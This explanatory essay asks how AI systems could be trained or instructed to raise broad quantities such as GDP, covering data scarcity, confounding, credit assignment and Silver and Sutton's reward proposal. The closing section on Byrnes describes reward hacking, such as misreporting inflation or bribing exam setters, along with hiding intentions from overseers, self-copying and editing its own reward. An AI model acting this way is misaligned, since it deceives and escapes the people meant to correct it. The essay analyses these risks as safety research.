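# Supervising AI systems asked to maximise broad real-world quantities

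## What is being asked of a system told to raise economic output?

A broad quantity is a real-world total or average, such as a country's economic output or life expectancy, that depends on very many causes and that nobody can measure from a single task. Governments and companies often want to raise such a quantity, and they can state that goal in one sentence. But artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly acquire their skills from large numbers of tasks whose results people can check soon afterwards, such as games of chess, which end within hours. A country's output over a decade can be observed only once, years after the decisions that shaped it, and many other things affect it in the meantime. People supervising a system with this kind of goal therefore have to give it feedback and check its decisions largely before they know the result.

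A finance ministry might ask an AI system to raise the country's real (inflation-adjusted) output per person over ten years. The system would read the ministry's statistics, draft budgets and tax schedules, and propose where to build a port or how many visas to grant to engineers. Everyone at the ministry understands the request, but it is much less clear what anyone could show the system to teach it to carry the request out.

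### How a system learns from feedback

A modern learning system is a program with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the program does better by some standard, and the feedback on how well it does is called the *training signal*.

The simplest signal is a label, which is the right answer to one case, such as a "7" attached to an image of a handwritten digit. In supervised learning, the training procedure compares the program's guess with the label and adjusts the parameters to bring the next guess a little closer. A demonstration works in much the same way but covers a whole stretch of behaviour, as when a person steers a robot arm through a task and the system learns to imitate the movements. Comparisons take less effort, because the person only looks at two attempts and picks the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train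 a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good people would judge an attempt to be, and then use its predictions where they would otherwise need a person.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on rewards. A reward is a number that scores how well an attempt went, without indicating what would have been better. The system tries something, and the training procedure makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely. Because nobody has to know the right move in advance, a system trained this way can become better at the task than the people who train it. But it needs many attempts, and the training procedure needs some way of working out which of many earlier actions caused the result, a problem known as *credit assignment*. If the ministry rewarded its system for growth at the end of the term, a single number would cover ten years of budgets, tax changes and building projects.

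### Who or what can supply the signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, sorts tasks by what can produce the training signal, meaning the labels or rewards a system learns from. For some tasks the signal is *algorithmic* because a program can produce it, as when it applies the rules of Go to determine who has won. Most useful tasks lack such a program, so people provide a *human* signal by labelling images, operating robots by remote control or judging the system's attempts. Christiano and colleagues named economic policy, advancing the frontier of science, and managing the security of a large computer network as tasks for which neither signal works. They described some of these as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do the task nor take in enough of what the system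 sees to judge its behaviour.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The table gives examples from Christiano and colleagues in 2018. A passenger can tell within minutes whether a car is driving well, but a transit system has to serve a whole city for decades, and no passenger or planner sees enough of it to score a proposed design with confidence. The researchers knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column, and proposed iterated amplification, in which a person builds up answers to hard questions with the help of copies of the system.

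Raising economic output fits this scheme less neatly than it first appears to. The signal is in a sense algorithmic, because a statistics agency publishes the figure and a few lines of code could turn it into a reward, but it arrives very late. Christiano and colleagues said a person might judge economic policy in the very long run by looking at several years of growth, but they called such feedback very slow to learn from. A Go program can play millions of games in training, while a century of ten-year policy results would provide only ten data points.

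The usual solution is to use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quantity people want. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Reported satisfaction may be a good guide at first, but a system trained hard to maximise it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The ministry's chosen figure could fail in the same way, since output is itself a proxy for something the ministry's citizens care about more.

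### What the output figure contains

The standard measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a statistics agency in the Commerce Department, calculates it. BEA's *What is GDP?* (2020) defines GDP as the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. It is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because some domestic spending pays for things made abroad. According to BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, only final goods count, which is equivalent to adding up what each producer makes and subtracting the inputs it used. The flour in a loaf of bread, for example, is counted only as part of the loaf's value. The ministry's target is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by the population.

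The figure is revised for years after it first appears. BEA (2026) describes a first estimate about 30 days after the end of each quarter, with a second and a third at about 60 and 90 days. The most complete sources, such as tax records, can take years to arrive, so BEA also revises its figures every autumn and makes a larger revision roughly every five years. The autumn revision generally covers the five most recent years, according to BEA's *GDP Update cycle in focus*. If the system's ten years ended in December 2036, the ministry would have a first figure for the last quarter around the end of January 2037 and, on the American timetable, could expect changes to it until about 2041.

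BEA found an average revision of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates of quarterly real growth from 2000 to 2024, though the revisions have been shrinking. The average gap between the first estimate and the latest available one was larger, at 1.3 points in annualised growth for 1996 to 2022 (BEA, 2023). On 25 November 2026, the agency raised its estimate for the third quarter of that year from 3.4% to 4.3%. The upward revision to investment came mainly from software, where another agency had revised its prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A system already rewarded for that quarter would have received the wrong reward, partly because of the revised software prices.

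How much measurement error matters depends on the period. Suppose one of the system's reforms really adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth every year. After ten years, output would be about 2.5% higher than otherwise, a good result for one reform. In any single quarter, however, the effect would be about a fifth of the average gap between the first growth figure and the latest. Over the decade, most of the error cancels because upward and downward revisions nearly balance. In the same BEA comparison, the average revision with its sign kept was only 0.1 points. Measurement error therefore makes quarterly GDP a poor reward for individual decisions but has fairly little effect on an assessment of the full ten years.

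Omissions are different because they don't cancel out. GDP excludes parents' care of their own children, volunteer work and illegal activities. BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics* notes that the agency has tracked unpaid work in the home, including cooking and cleaning, for nearly 30 years, but in a separate account. When a parent takes a job and pays a nursery, GDP rises by the value of both the new work and the nursery's services, although the childcare has only moved from the home to the nursery. A system rewarded for raising GDP would have reason to favour such changes whether or not families wanted them.

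### When output and prosperity come apart

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, thinks there is a deeper problem that adding the missing items would not fix. His paper *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) starts from the way statisticians combine different goods into one growth rate. They weight each good's growth by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption.

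Now imagine an economy with only one product, food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Real growth is 5%. Then someone invents the string quartet. After a short start-up period the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year, while food goes on growing exactly as before. Writing *s* for the share of spending that goes to food, measured growth in per cent is now

growth = 5*s* + 1(1 − *s*).

With spending split evenly, measured growth is 3%. The share spent on food then keeps falling, because a person can benefit from only so much food in a day. As food becomes abundant, an extra helping is worth less, and people spend more of their money on music, which is scarcer. Measured growth falls towards 1%. Nobody is worse off, since people eat as much as they would have anyway and have music as well, but after enough years real GDP is lower than it would have been if nobody had invented quartets.

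Ten years of growth at 5% raise output by 63%, while ten years at 3%, the rate a constant even split would give, raise it by 34%. If the ministry's system ran this small economy and its reward were measured growth, it would do best to prevent the invention. Trammell remarks that a ban on string quartets would make real GDP grow faster. Real GDP also depends on an economy's history, not only on what people end up with. If the quartets arrive and later disappear, people have the same food as in a world that never had them, but real GDP is lower.

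Trammell also explains that the problem would vanish only if everyone had the same tastes and rich and poor divided their budgets in the same proportions (economists call such preferences homothetic). Measured real consumption would then rise only when people became better off, and the order of events wouldn't matter. In reality, a starving person spends a far larger share of their budget on basic calories than a billionaire does.

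GDP follows prosperity closely across countries in the same year and across years in the same country, as Trammell accepts. His claim is about comparisons between possible futures, which a system choosing policies has to make. He expects the link to be weak there over horizons of at least 20 years or so, twice the ministry's term. He declines to say how likely the various futures are, so the claim rests on examples and his judgement. New goods do not always grow slowly, and he mentions that semiconductors outpaced many older products. He thinks variety can still hold growth down because researchers have to spread themselves over more products, and because new products start out expensive and in small quantities, when producers have had little practice in making them. For a ten-year goal, this looks like a real distortion of the target, but probably not a reason to treat GDP growth as worthless.

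### Defining, measuring and influencing

People who object to GDP as a goal for an AI system often treat three difficulties as one. A quantity can be hard to define, hard to measure, or hard to learn to influence, and each difficulty can occur without the others. The number of fish in the North Sea is clearly defined, but no one can count them all. The number of births in a country is clearly defined and registries count it well, but it can still be hard to learn which policies would raise it.

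The problem with the string quartets lies in how real GDP is defined. Given people's tastes, better data collection cannot make it a consistent measure of how well off people are. Unpaid childcare and free software, by contrast, are what Trammell calls "mere measurement issues", which better surveys could in principle fix.

A measure can be closer than GDP to what people want but far less certain. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose to track living standards through the amounts people will pay to avoid small risks of death, since that willingness reflects everything they value in the life ahead of them, including new goods. By this method, lifetime wellbeing in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, against roughly a doubling on conventional calculations. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term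 government debt, the same method shows a fall of more than half. According to the UN's *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), a panel of experts it appointed recommends a dashboard of indicators to complement GDP, which the panel's members complain ignores inequality, environmental damage, health and peace. A government can use a dashboard without combining its indicators, but before a system can maximise one, somebody has to decide how much health is worth how much output.

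Even if all of these problems were solved and a perfect index of prosperity were published every morning, the system would still have to work out which of last year's decisions had moved the index, and what the index would have been under a different budget. Better statistics would not resolve this difficulty of influence. They would only allow the ministry to begin working on it.

### Training on a goal and instructing with it

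"An AI that maximises GDP" can mean two things. The ministry could *train* a system on the goal by computing a reward from output growth and letting the training procedure adjust the system's parameters. Or it could take a system that a developer has already trained on other things and *instruct* it to raise real output per person over ten years. Instructing the system leaves its parameters unchanged. It may read every GDP release and change its plans in response, but it does so with the skills and inclinations it already had.

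A ministry could instruct an AI system today to raise economic growth, without the many results needed to train a system on growth. The instructed system's competence at economic policy would have to come from the text it learned to predict and the shorter tasks on which its developer rewarded it. Researchers call this application of earlier learning to a new task *transfer*.

The two systems also go wrong in different ways. A system trained on the growth figure would tend to learn whatever raised it, including moving childcare into nurseries or suppressing slow-growing new products. An instructed system might correctly infer that the ministry wants none of that, but whether it acts on this depends on how its earlier training taught it to treat instructions. If its theory of growth is mistaken, no reward computed from economic output will correct the parameters behind the mistake.

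In practice the two can mix. A developer might reward a system for plans that economists rate highly, or for profits in a simulated market, and the ministry might then instruct the finished system to raise output. The rewards would have been based on proxies for output, so the ministry would need to know about both the rewards and the instruction to predict what the system will do with a budget.

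## Why are there so few examples to learn from?

To train a system on output growth, a developer would need many cases in which a government made a decision and statisticians later established its effect on output. When Christiano and colleagues trained models on puzzles such as finding the distance between two points on a map of 64 connected points, ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. If each of 185 countries supplied one example a year, collecting ten million would take about 54,000 years. Systems that have already learned a great deal from text can learn a new task from far fewer examples, but even a few thousand reliable ones would be hard to find for economic policy.

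### How much data a small effect needs

Suppose the ministry's system recommends a reform that adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, output is about 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain most finance ministers would welcome. But suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, meaning it falls within 2.5 points of its average in roughly two years out of three. The reform's effect is a twenty-fifth of that standard deviation, so one good year after the reform is almost no evidence of whether it worked.

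Statisticians can calculate how many years of data would settle the matter. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's *power*). If they compare two groups of equal size, one with the reform and one without, the number of country-years they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth, δ is the effect of the reform, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With σ/δ equal to 25, n is about 9,800, so a single country would need 9,800 years of data with the reform and another 9,800 without it. Because the formula squares the ratio, a reform half as strong would need four times as much data.

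Revisions to GDP add to the noise. The estimate of American growth in the first quarter of 2026 went from 2.0% to 1.6% and then to 2.1% (Haver Analytics, 2026), and each revision was at least four times the size of the reform's effect.

### Country-years that repeat one another

Economists often compare growth across countries with Feenstra, Inklaar and Timmer's *Penn World Table version 11.0* (2025), which covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023. Each growth rate needs two consecutive years, so the table can contain at most 185 × 73, or 13,505, annual growth rates. The calculation above requires 19,600 in total. The table would fall short by nearly a third, even if exactly half of its growth rates had been recorded under the reform.

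That gap is larger than it may look, because the formula wrongly assumes that every country-year is independent of the others. A civil war depresses growth for several years in a row. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 hit most countries at once. Policies also last, so thirty years under one tax code are closer to one experiment than to thirty.

*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) found that countries' average annual growth over a decade had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 percentage points. If growth in single years had that spread and each year were independent, good and bad years would largely cancel, and the decade averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points (2.5 divided by the square root of ten). So either single years vary much more than this calculation assumes, or good and bad years come in runs, and probably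 both are true.

For a ten-year goal it makes more sense to count country-decades, and the Penn World Table contains at most 1,295 of them (185 countries × 7 decades). With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and an even split, the smallest effect economists could reliably detect would be about 0.4 points a year. Detecting a reform worth a quarter of a point a year would take about 3,100 country-decades. Economists can reduce the noise by adjusting for known causes, such as wars and export prices, but even if they removed half of the variance, they would still need nearly 1,600.

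Detecting large effects takes far less data. A reform that added a point a year would be detectable in about 200 country-decades, provided that the countries adopting it were chosen at random.

### Policies respond to conditions

Chance rarely decides such things. Imagine a country where output would shrink by 2% in a slump and grow by 2% in a normal year. The government spends extra money in every slump, which raises growth by one point, and never in normal years. Its statistics then show growth of −1% in years with extra spending and 2% in years without. The comparison gives

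observed difference = effect + difference in conditions = 1 + (−4) = −3.

A system that learned from these figures would conclude that the spending lowers growth by three points, when it actually raises growth by one. The mistake comes from *confounding*, in which something else (here the slump) influences both the decision and the result. Another thousand years of data from the same behaviour would make the estimate of −3 more precise but would not correct it.

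In *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that the standard statistical comparison of growth with policy cannot show whether policies work when governments choose them systematically to serve economic or political aims.

Easterly and colleagues found a real case of the problem. Economists had often treated the black market premium, which is how much more foreign currency costs on the black market than at the official rate, as a sign of bad policy. But wars raised the premium, and good export prices lowered it. When they added such shocks to their analysis of the 1980s, the premium's apparent effect on growth fell by half. A system trained on the simpler analysis would have attributed some of the effects of these shocks to policy.

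One response is to compare each country with itself, before and after a reform. Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, reported that such studies did not show the expected effects of policy in countries that had opened to trade or brought down inflation. He was answering World Bank researchers who had concluded that better policy could halve poverty rates in developing countries. His result counts against very large effects but does not rule out moderate ones. If fifty countries reformed and economists compared the decade before with the decade after, random variation alone would hide any effect smaller than about 1.25 points a year.

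All of these comparisons try to reconstruct the *counterfactual*, the growth that the same country would have had in the same years without the reform. A Go program can return to a position, play a different move and compare the results. The ministry can observe the decade under only one set of policies, so it must estimate what would have happened without the reform from countries or years that differ in other ways too.

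### Old lessons and costly experiments

Data also become less useful with age. Across the countries that Easterly and colleagues studied, growth in one decade had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with growth in the next, where 1 would mean that the countries kept the same relative positions. Education levels, investment and other national characteristics that economists use to explain growth were much steadier, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. A few famous exceptions made growth look steadier than it was. Without Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the correlation between growth in 1960–73 and in 1974–88 would have been half as high. A system that had learned in 1970 to copy the fastest-growing countries would mostly have copied countries that did not stay among the fastest.

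The researchers offered two explanations. Shocks may matter more than national characteristics, or worldwide technology may set every country's long-run growth rate while national characteristics determine how rich each country is relative to others. In the second case, good policy could still make a country much richer, but the country would grow faster only for a time, and the system would have to look for the effect in the right years. The figures end in 1988, so they cannot show whether growth has become steadier since.

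People also adapt to policies, which can make a good example misleading once a government acts on it. A surprise tax rebate may raise spending, but if the government repeats it every spring, households come to expect it and plan around it.

Long delays make this worse. If the ministry reformed primary schools in its first year, the first pupils would be about sixteen when the ten years ended. The final output figure would reflect the reform's cost but hardly any of what the pupils had learned. Waiting another twenty years would capture more of the benefit, but by then the lesson would be about the schools and jobs of a generation earlier.

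A reinforcement learner normally gets its own data by trying many actions, including bad ones. A bad move in a game does no harm outside it, but in a country that produces $1 trillion a year, a trial policy that lowered output by 1% would cost $10 billion for every year it lasted, and some of the people affected would lose their jobs or homes. Governments therefore try only policies they expect to work, so the record contains few examples of other policies.

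### One result, thousands of decisions

Even if the ministry could measure the result perfectly, it would still have to work out which of its system's decisions, perhaps thousands over ten years, helped or hurt that result. This is called the credit assignment problem. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a good final result reinforces every decision, including the mistakes. Over many attempts, the mistakes can be identified because they appear more often in bad attempts than in good ones.

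How many attempts this takes depends on the number of decisions. Suppose the system takes N decisions, each between two options, and at first picks at random. The better option raises final output by 0.1%, the worse lowers it by 0.1%, and nothing else affects the economy. To judge one decision, the training procedure compares the results that followed each of its two options. But the other N − 1 decisions have moved those results as well. Their variances add up, so the variance of the result around the effect of interest is

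(N − 1) × 0.1²

in squared percentage points. It grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions, while the effect of the one decision stays the same size.

| Number of decisions | Variance from the other decisions | Ten-year terms needed to judge one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | about 70 |
| 100 | 1 | about 780 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 7,800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 78,000 |

The right-hand column uses the same 5% and 80% standards as before. Statisticians could manage with fewer terms by estimating all the effects together, but they would still need at least about 1,000 terms to find 1,000 unknown effects. They would need more if the decisions depended on one another, as when a port is worth building only if a railway reaches it.

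Outside events make the task harder still. If they make a country's average annual growth over a decade vary by 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), its output at the end varies by roughly 25%, a variance of about 625. With 1,000 decisions, the decisions together contribute a variance of only 10.

Developers of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, face a smaller version of the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credit assignment as the core bottleneck when the only feedback is whether the agent completed the task, and notes that it becomes more severe as the sequence of actions grows more complex. Researchers have tried several ways around it:

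- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that looks back from the outcome to improve the estimated value of each step.
- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt, which is coarse, with comparisons between single steps, which are finer but noisier. The mix differs from step to step and depends on how improbable the model's own response was. In tests on simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop, the method had the highest average success rates of those compared.
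- *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a critic, a second model that learns from final successes and failures to rate individual actions. Success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points.

These gains are useful, but they come from tasks that an agent can attempt repeatedly. Although the methods extract more information from each attempt, they don't provide more attempts, and an agent can run a country between 2027 and 2036 only once.

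### Could anyone train a chief executive?

In 2020, Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, made a similar argument about companies. He expected that training AI systems directly on tasks with plentiful data would produce superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might also automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He thought a chief executive's job was different in kind, because the right choices about a company's direction, hiring and speeches depend on its industry, size, culture, competitors and government, and on how all of these will change over decades.

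Ngo saw two obstacles to training a system on the job of chief executive. The job's context is so broad that he thought it virtually impossible to generate large amounts of training data by simulating it. There are also too few real chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. He thought an enormous research and engineering effort, with help from narrower AI systems, might succeed, but he expected systems that carry over general skills from other tasks to do the job first.

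His claim about numbers is the weaker of the two. Millions of people run small businesses, and many of those businesses file accounts every year. Examples are scarce because the context is so broad. The owner of a bakery and the head of a carmaker face such different choices that pooling their accounts is of limited use to a developer. The same applies to finance ministries, and there are fewer than about two hundred of those. What works in an oil exporter with a young population may fail in an ageing country that imports its fuel.

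Ngo again linked scarce data to long tasks in a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but has to learn more from less data when data is scarce or the time horizon is long. He expected AI systems to become competent at tasks lasting minutes, hours or perhaps a day before they could manage strategically important ones that take six months or a year, such as starting a company.

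### Where real experiments supply examples

Ngo's argument applies to the job as a whole, but parts of the job can have many examples. Online companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compare what the visitors do. Because the groups differ only by chance, the comparison is free of confounding. The test also solves the credit assignment problem for that one decision, since everything else the company does affects both groups alike. A system could learn a great deal from thousands of such tests about prices, advertisements and page layouts, but little about whether to buy a competitor.

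Governments and researchers can run randomised trials on people, schools or firms. Suppose the ministry offers a management course to randomly chosen firms, and the course adds 2 points to sales growth, which has a standard deviation of 50 points across firms. The ratio of noise to effect is 25, the same as for the growth reform, so the trial also needs about 9,800 cases in each group. But a medium-sized country has hundreds of thousands of firms, and the ministry could have its answer within a year or two.

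Researchers can sometimes learn from a *natural experiment*, in which a rule or accident unrelated to people's prospects decides who gets a policy. In 2008, for example, the American state of Oregon had too few places in its public health insurance scheme for low-income adults and drew names by lottery, which allowed researchers to compare winners with losers. Changes in world prices can provide similar evidence about whole countries, because a small exporter has little influence over them. Easterly and colleagues estimated that in the 1980s an improvement in export and import prices worth 1% of GDP a year raised annual growth by about 0.85 points. That is a large effect on the quantity the ministry cares about, but no ministry can choose such an improvement in prices.

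Trials are also easiest to run on small units such as single shops, but their results are then least informative about the total. Suppose half the shops in a town take the management course and win customers from the other half, so that sales rise by 1% in the trained shops and fall by 1% in the rest. The trial correctly measures a gap of two points, but the town's total sales have not changed. Researchers can get around this by randomising whole districts, but then they have far fewer cases. With 400 districts split evenly between the two groups, and a standard deviation of 3 points in district growth, they could detect only effects of about 0.8 points or more. Even this trial would overstate the gain if the customers came from other districts, and the country as a whole provides only one case.

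Experiments can teach a system how households and firms respond to many individual policies. They can show, for example, whether a tax credit brings people into work or a subsidy leads firms to buy machines. These responses affect output by changing hours worked and productivity. Experiments within one country reveal much less about factors that affect the whole economy at once, such as the central bank's interest rate, the exchange rate, the general level of wages or investors' trust in the courts. Few trials also run long enough to show effects after ten years.

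The ministry would still have to combine the reforms. Ngo's enormous effort might give it reliable trial results for thirty separate reforms, each of which it could adopt or leave out. That makes just over a billion possible packages, and the ministry will see ten years of output under only one of them.

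## Can the measured outcome itself be the reward?

The ministry will see the ten-year result only once, but other economic figures arrive every month. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that AI systems learn mainly from measurements like these. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

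Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action before anyone knows its consequences. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. If the ministry's economists wrongly believe that a land tax lowers growth, a system trained on their ratings will stop proposing one. Silver and Sutton instead want *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts. People can still supply these, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. A baker who rates the recipe on paper is prejudging it.

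Their main example of recent success is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with software that checks each step. But an economy, unlike proof-checking software, doesn't respond quickly or apply exact rules.

### From a request to a reward

Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurements that could serve as rewards, including profit, income, exam results, productivity and economic indicators. A system could maximise one of them, but then its users could not direct it towards anything else. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a second component, a neural network that turns the user's request and data about the surroundings into a single number, the reward. If the user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and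 steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and training uses these reports to correct the network's choice of measurements.

Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level (two-level) optimisation. They give no equations for it, but in the simplest version the reward in period *t* would be a weighted sum of *k* measurements:

r(t) = w₁g₁(t) + w₂g₂(t) + … + wₖgₖ(t)

Each *g* is a measurement and each *w* is the weight that the network gives it. At the lower level, the system takes the weights as fixed and looks for the behaviour π that earns the most reward on average:

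π*(w) = the π that maximises the expected value of r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

At the upper level, training looks for the weights that lead to behaviour the user likes:

w* = the w that maximises the user's expected satisfaction with π*(w)

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning, because the lower level can use a constant stream of measurements while the upper level needs only occasional reports from people.

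### Where the delay returns

In the ministry's case, the measurements might include monthly employment, quarterly investment and output, and yearly exam results. The lower level then receives a reward soon after each decision. The credit assignment problem remains, but the system doesn't have to wait ten years for its first reward.

The upper level does have to wait, because how much a rise in exam results should count against a rise in investment depends on how each will affect output later in the decade, and the ministry doesn't know that. Suppose the system proposes a tax holiday for companies and pays for it by cutting school budgets. Output is slightly higher for three years, but by the tenth year it is 1% lower than it would have been. If officials report their satisfaction every quarter, the network receives twelve favourable reports before any harm appears, and training will have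 increased the weight on current output. Those reports are prejudgements, because the officials give them before they know the ten-year result. If they wait for that result, the network gets one report per decade.

The fitness example is easier because many people can share one network. A company with a million users could check which changes in sleep or heart rate in the first month correlated with user satisfaction a year later. Pooling reports from finance ministries would help much less because there are few ministries and their economies differ widely.

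Reinforcement learning has a standard way to handle delay within a task, and Silver and Sutton expect better versions of it. The system learns a *value function*, an estimate V of the reward still to come from a given situation. In temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton introduced, training adjusts the estimate for one situation towards the estimate for the situation that follows:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × [r + V(next) − V(now)]

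Here *r* is any reward received in between, and α sets how far each adjustment goes. In backgammon, suppose the program estimates a 60% chance of winning, makes a move and then estimates 70%. With α at 0.1, training raises the first estimate to 61% without waiting for the game to end. But the 70% estimate is useful only because the program has finished many games from similar positions. The ministry's system would have no finished decades from which to learn what a good investment figure in 2028 means for output in 2036. It would need other evidence linking the two, such as the surrogate indices that economists build from early indicators.

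Silver and Sutton themselves point out that an AI system cannot learn from physical experience faster than the experience happens. Trials of a new drug still take time, even if AI helped design the drug. They think this could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. It would also slow the ministry's system.

### What has happened since

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Fortune, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe to date. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to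 Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

The people the company has hired have mostly worked on games and prediction. Kahn named six senior recruits in September. Three had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II as well as the best human players, and another had helped build weather forecasting models. The company confirmed the appointments but declined to comment further.

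*Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, a profile in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that Silver told WIRED a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics by itself. The profile describes agents that learn by trial and error with the help of world models, which are internal simulations of how their surroundings respond, and mentions robotics and power grids as applications. A power grid would suit the method much better than a national economy, since operators can measure a change in supply or demand almost at once. The news coverage so far concerns money, computers and staff, so it offers no evidence about how well the approach works outside games.

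Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, a system that stopped learning in the ministry's first year would be increasingly out of date by its tenth. A system that keeps learning has a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

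### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning systems safe motivations, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning. But *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that their plan for controlling such AI would fail.

Rewarding a system for the measured outcome can lead to specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the system earns reward in ways its designers did not want. A fitness system rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A sufficiently powerful one could force the user to exercise. A system asked to help the user learn Spanish over five years could bribe whoever sets the exam.

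A system could exploit the ministry's figures in similar ways. Real growth is roughly the growth in spending minus inflation, so if spending rises by 5% and prices by 3%, real growth is about 2%. A system that persuaded statisticians to record inflation as 2% would raise measured growth to 3% without any increase in output. The ministry could keep the system away from the statistics agency, but it would find it harder to prevent legal ways of raising the figure, such as moving childcare from homes into nurseries.

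Systems can game user satisfaction too, as Christiano and colleagues warned. On the upper level, Byrnes imagines a network that can choose any weighting of 100 measurements. He argues that if every weighting would reward dangerous behaviour, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. That premise is plausible for a system with great power to act, since it could raise almost any measurement by taking control of whoever records it. It is less plausible for a system that can only submit draft budgets to a minister, because many weightings would then produce bad budgets but nothing worse.

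His next objection concerns the value function, which the system uses to choose between plans because it cannot see the reward for a plan it has not yet carried out. Training keeps the function's estimates close to the true rewards in familiar situations, but the estimates can differ from the rewards in new ones, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse addictive drugs because of what they have learned to value, even though the brain's reward for taking the drug would be high. Similarly, a system that learned during years of population growth that housebuilding precedes higher output might go on favouring it after the population began to shrink. The output figures would eventually correct the estimate, but only after the ministry had paid for the houses. Byrnes is more worried about plans that leave no chance for correction, such as copying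 itself to computers its developers do not control or editing its own reward.

The third objection is that the way developers normally deal with such failures may stop working. They train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward or the training environment. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a while. But a system that is good at planning will take likely obstacles into account, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If the system's goal differs from what the developers want, being switched off or altered is one of those obstacles. The system might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it. They could see years of impressive and profitable results before correction suddenly failed.

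For this to happen, the system must aim for results far enough in the future that a correction would interfere with them, and it must be able to outwit the people correcting it. A reward for ten-year output would tend to produce long-term aims, if the training worked at all. Whether the system could outwit its overseers depends on its abilities and on how much access the ministry gives it.

Byrnes also limits his argument to systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and he thinks they take on much of people's ordinary decency by doing so. He treats a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is harmless, but notes that bad behaviour has become more common as developers have added more reinforcement learning. A ministry that used a language model with a little extra training on economic data would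 face less of the danger he describes than one that used the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want to build.

### How well the replies work

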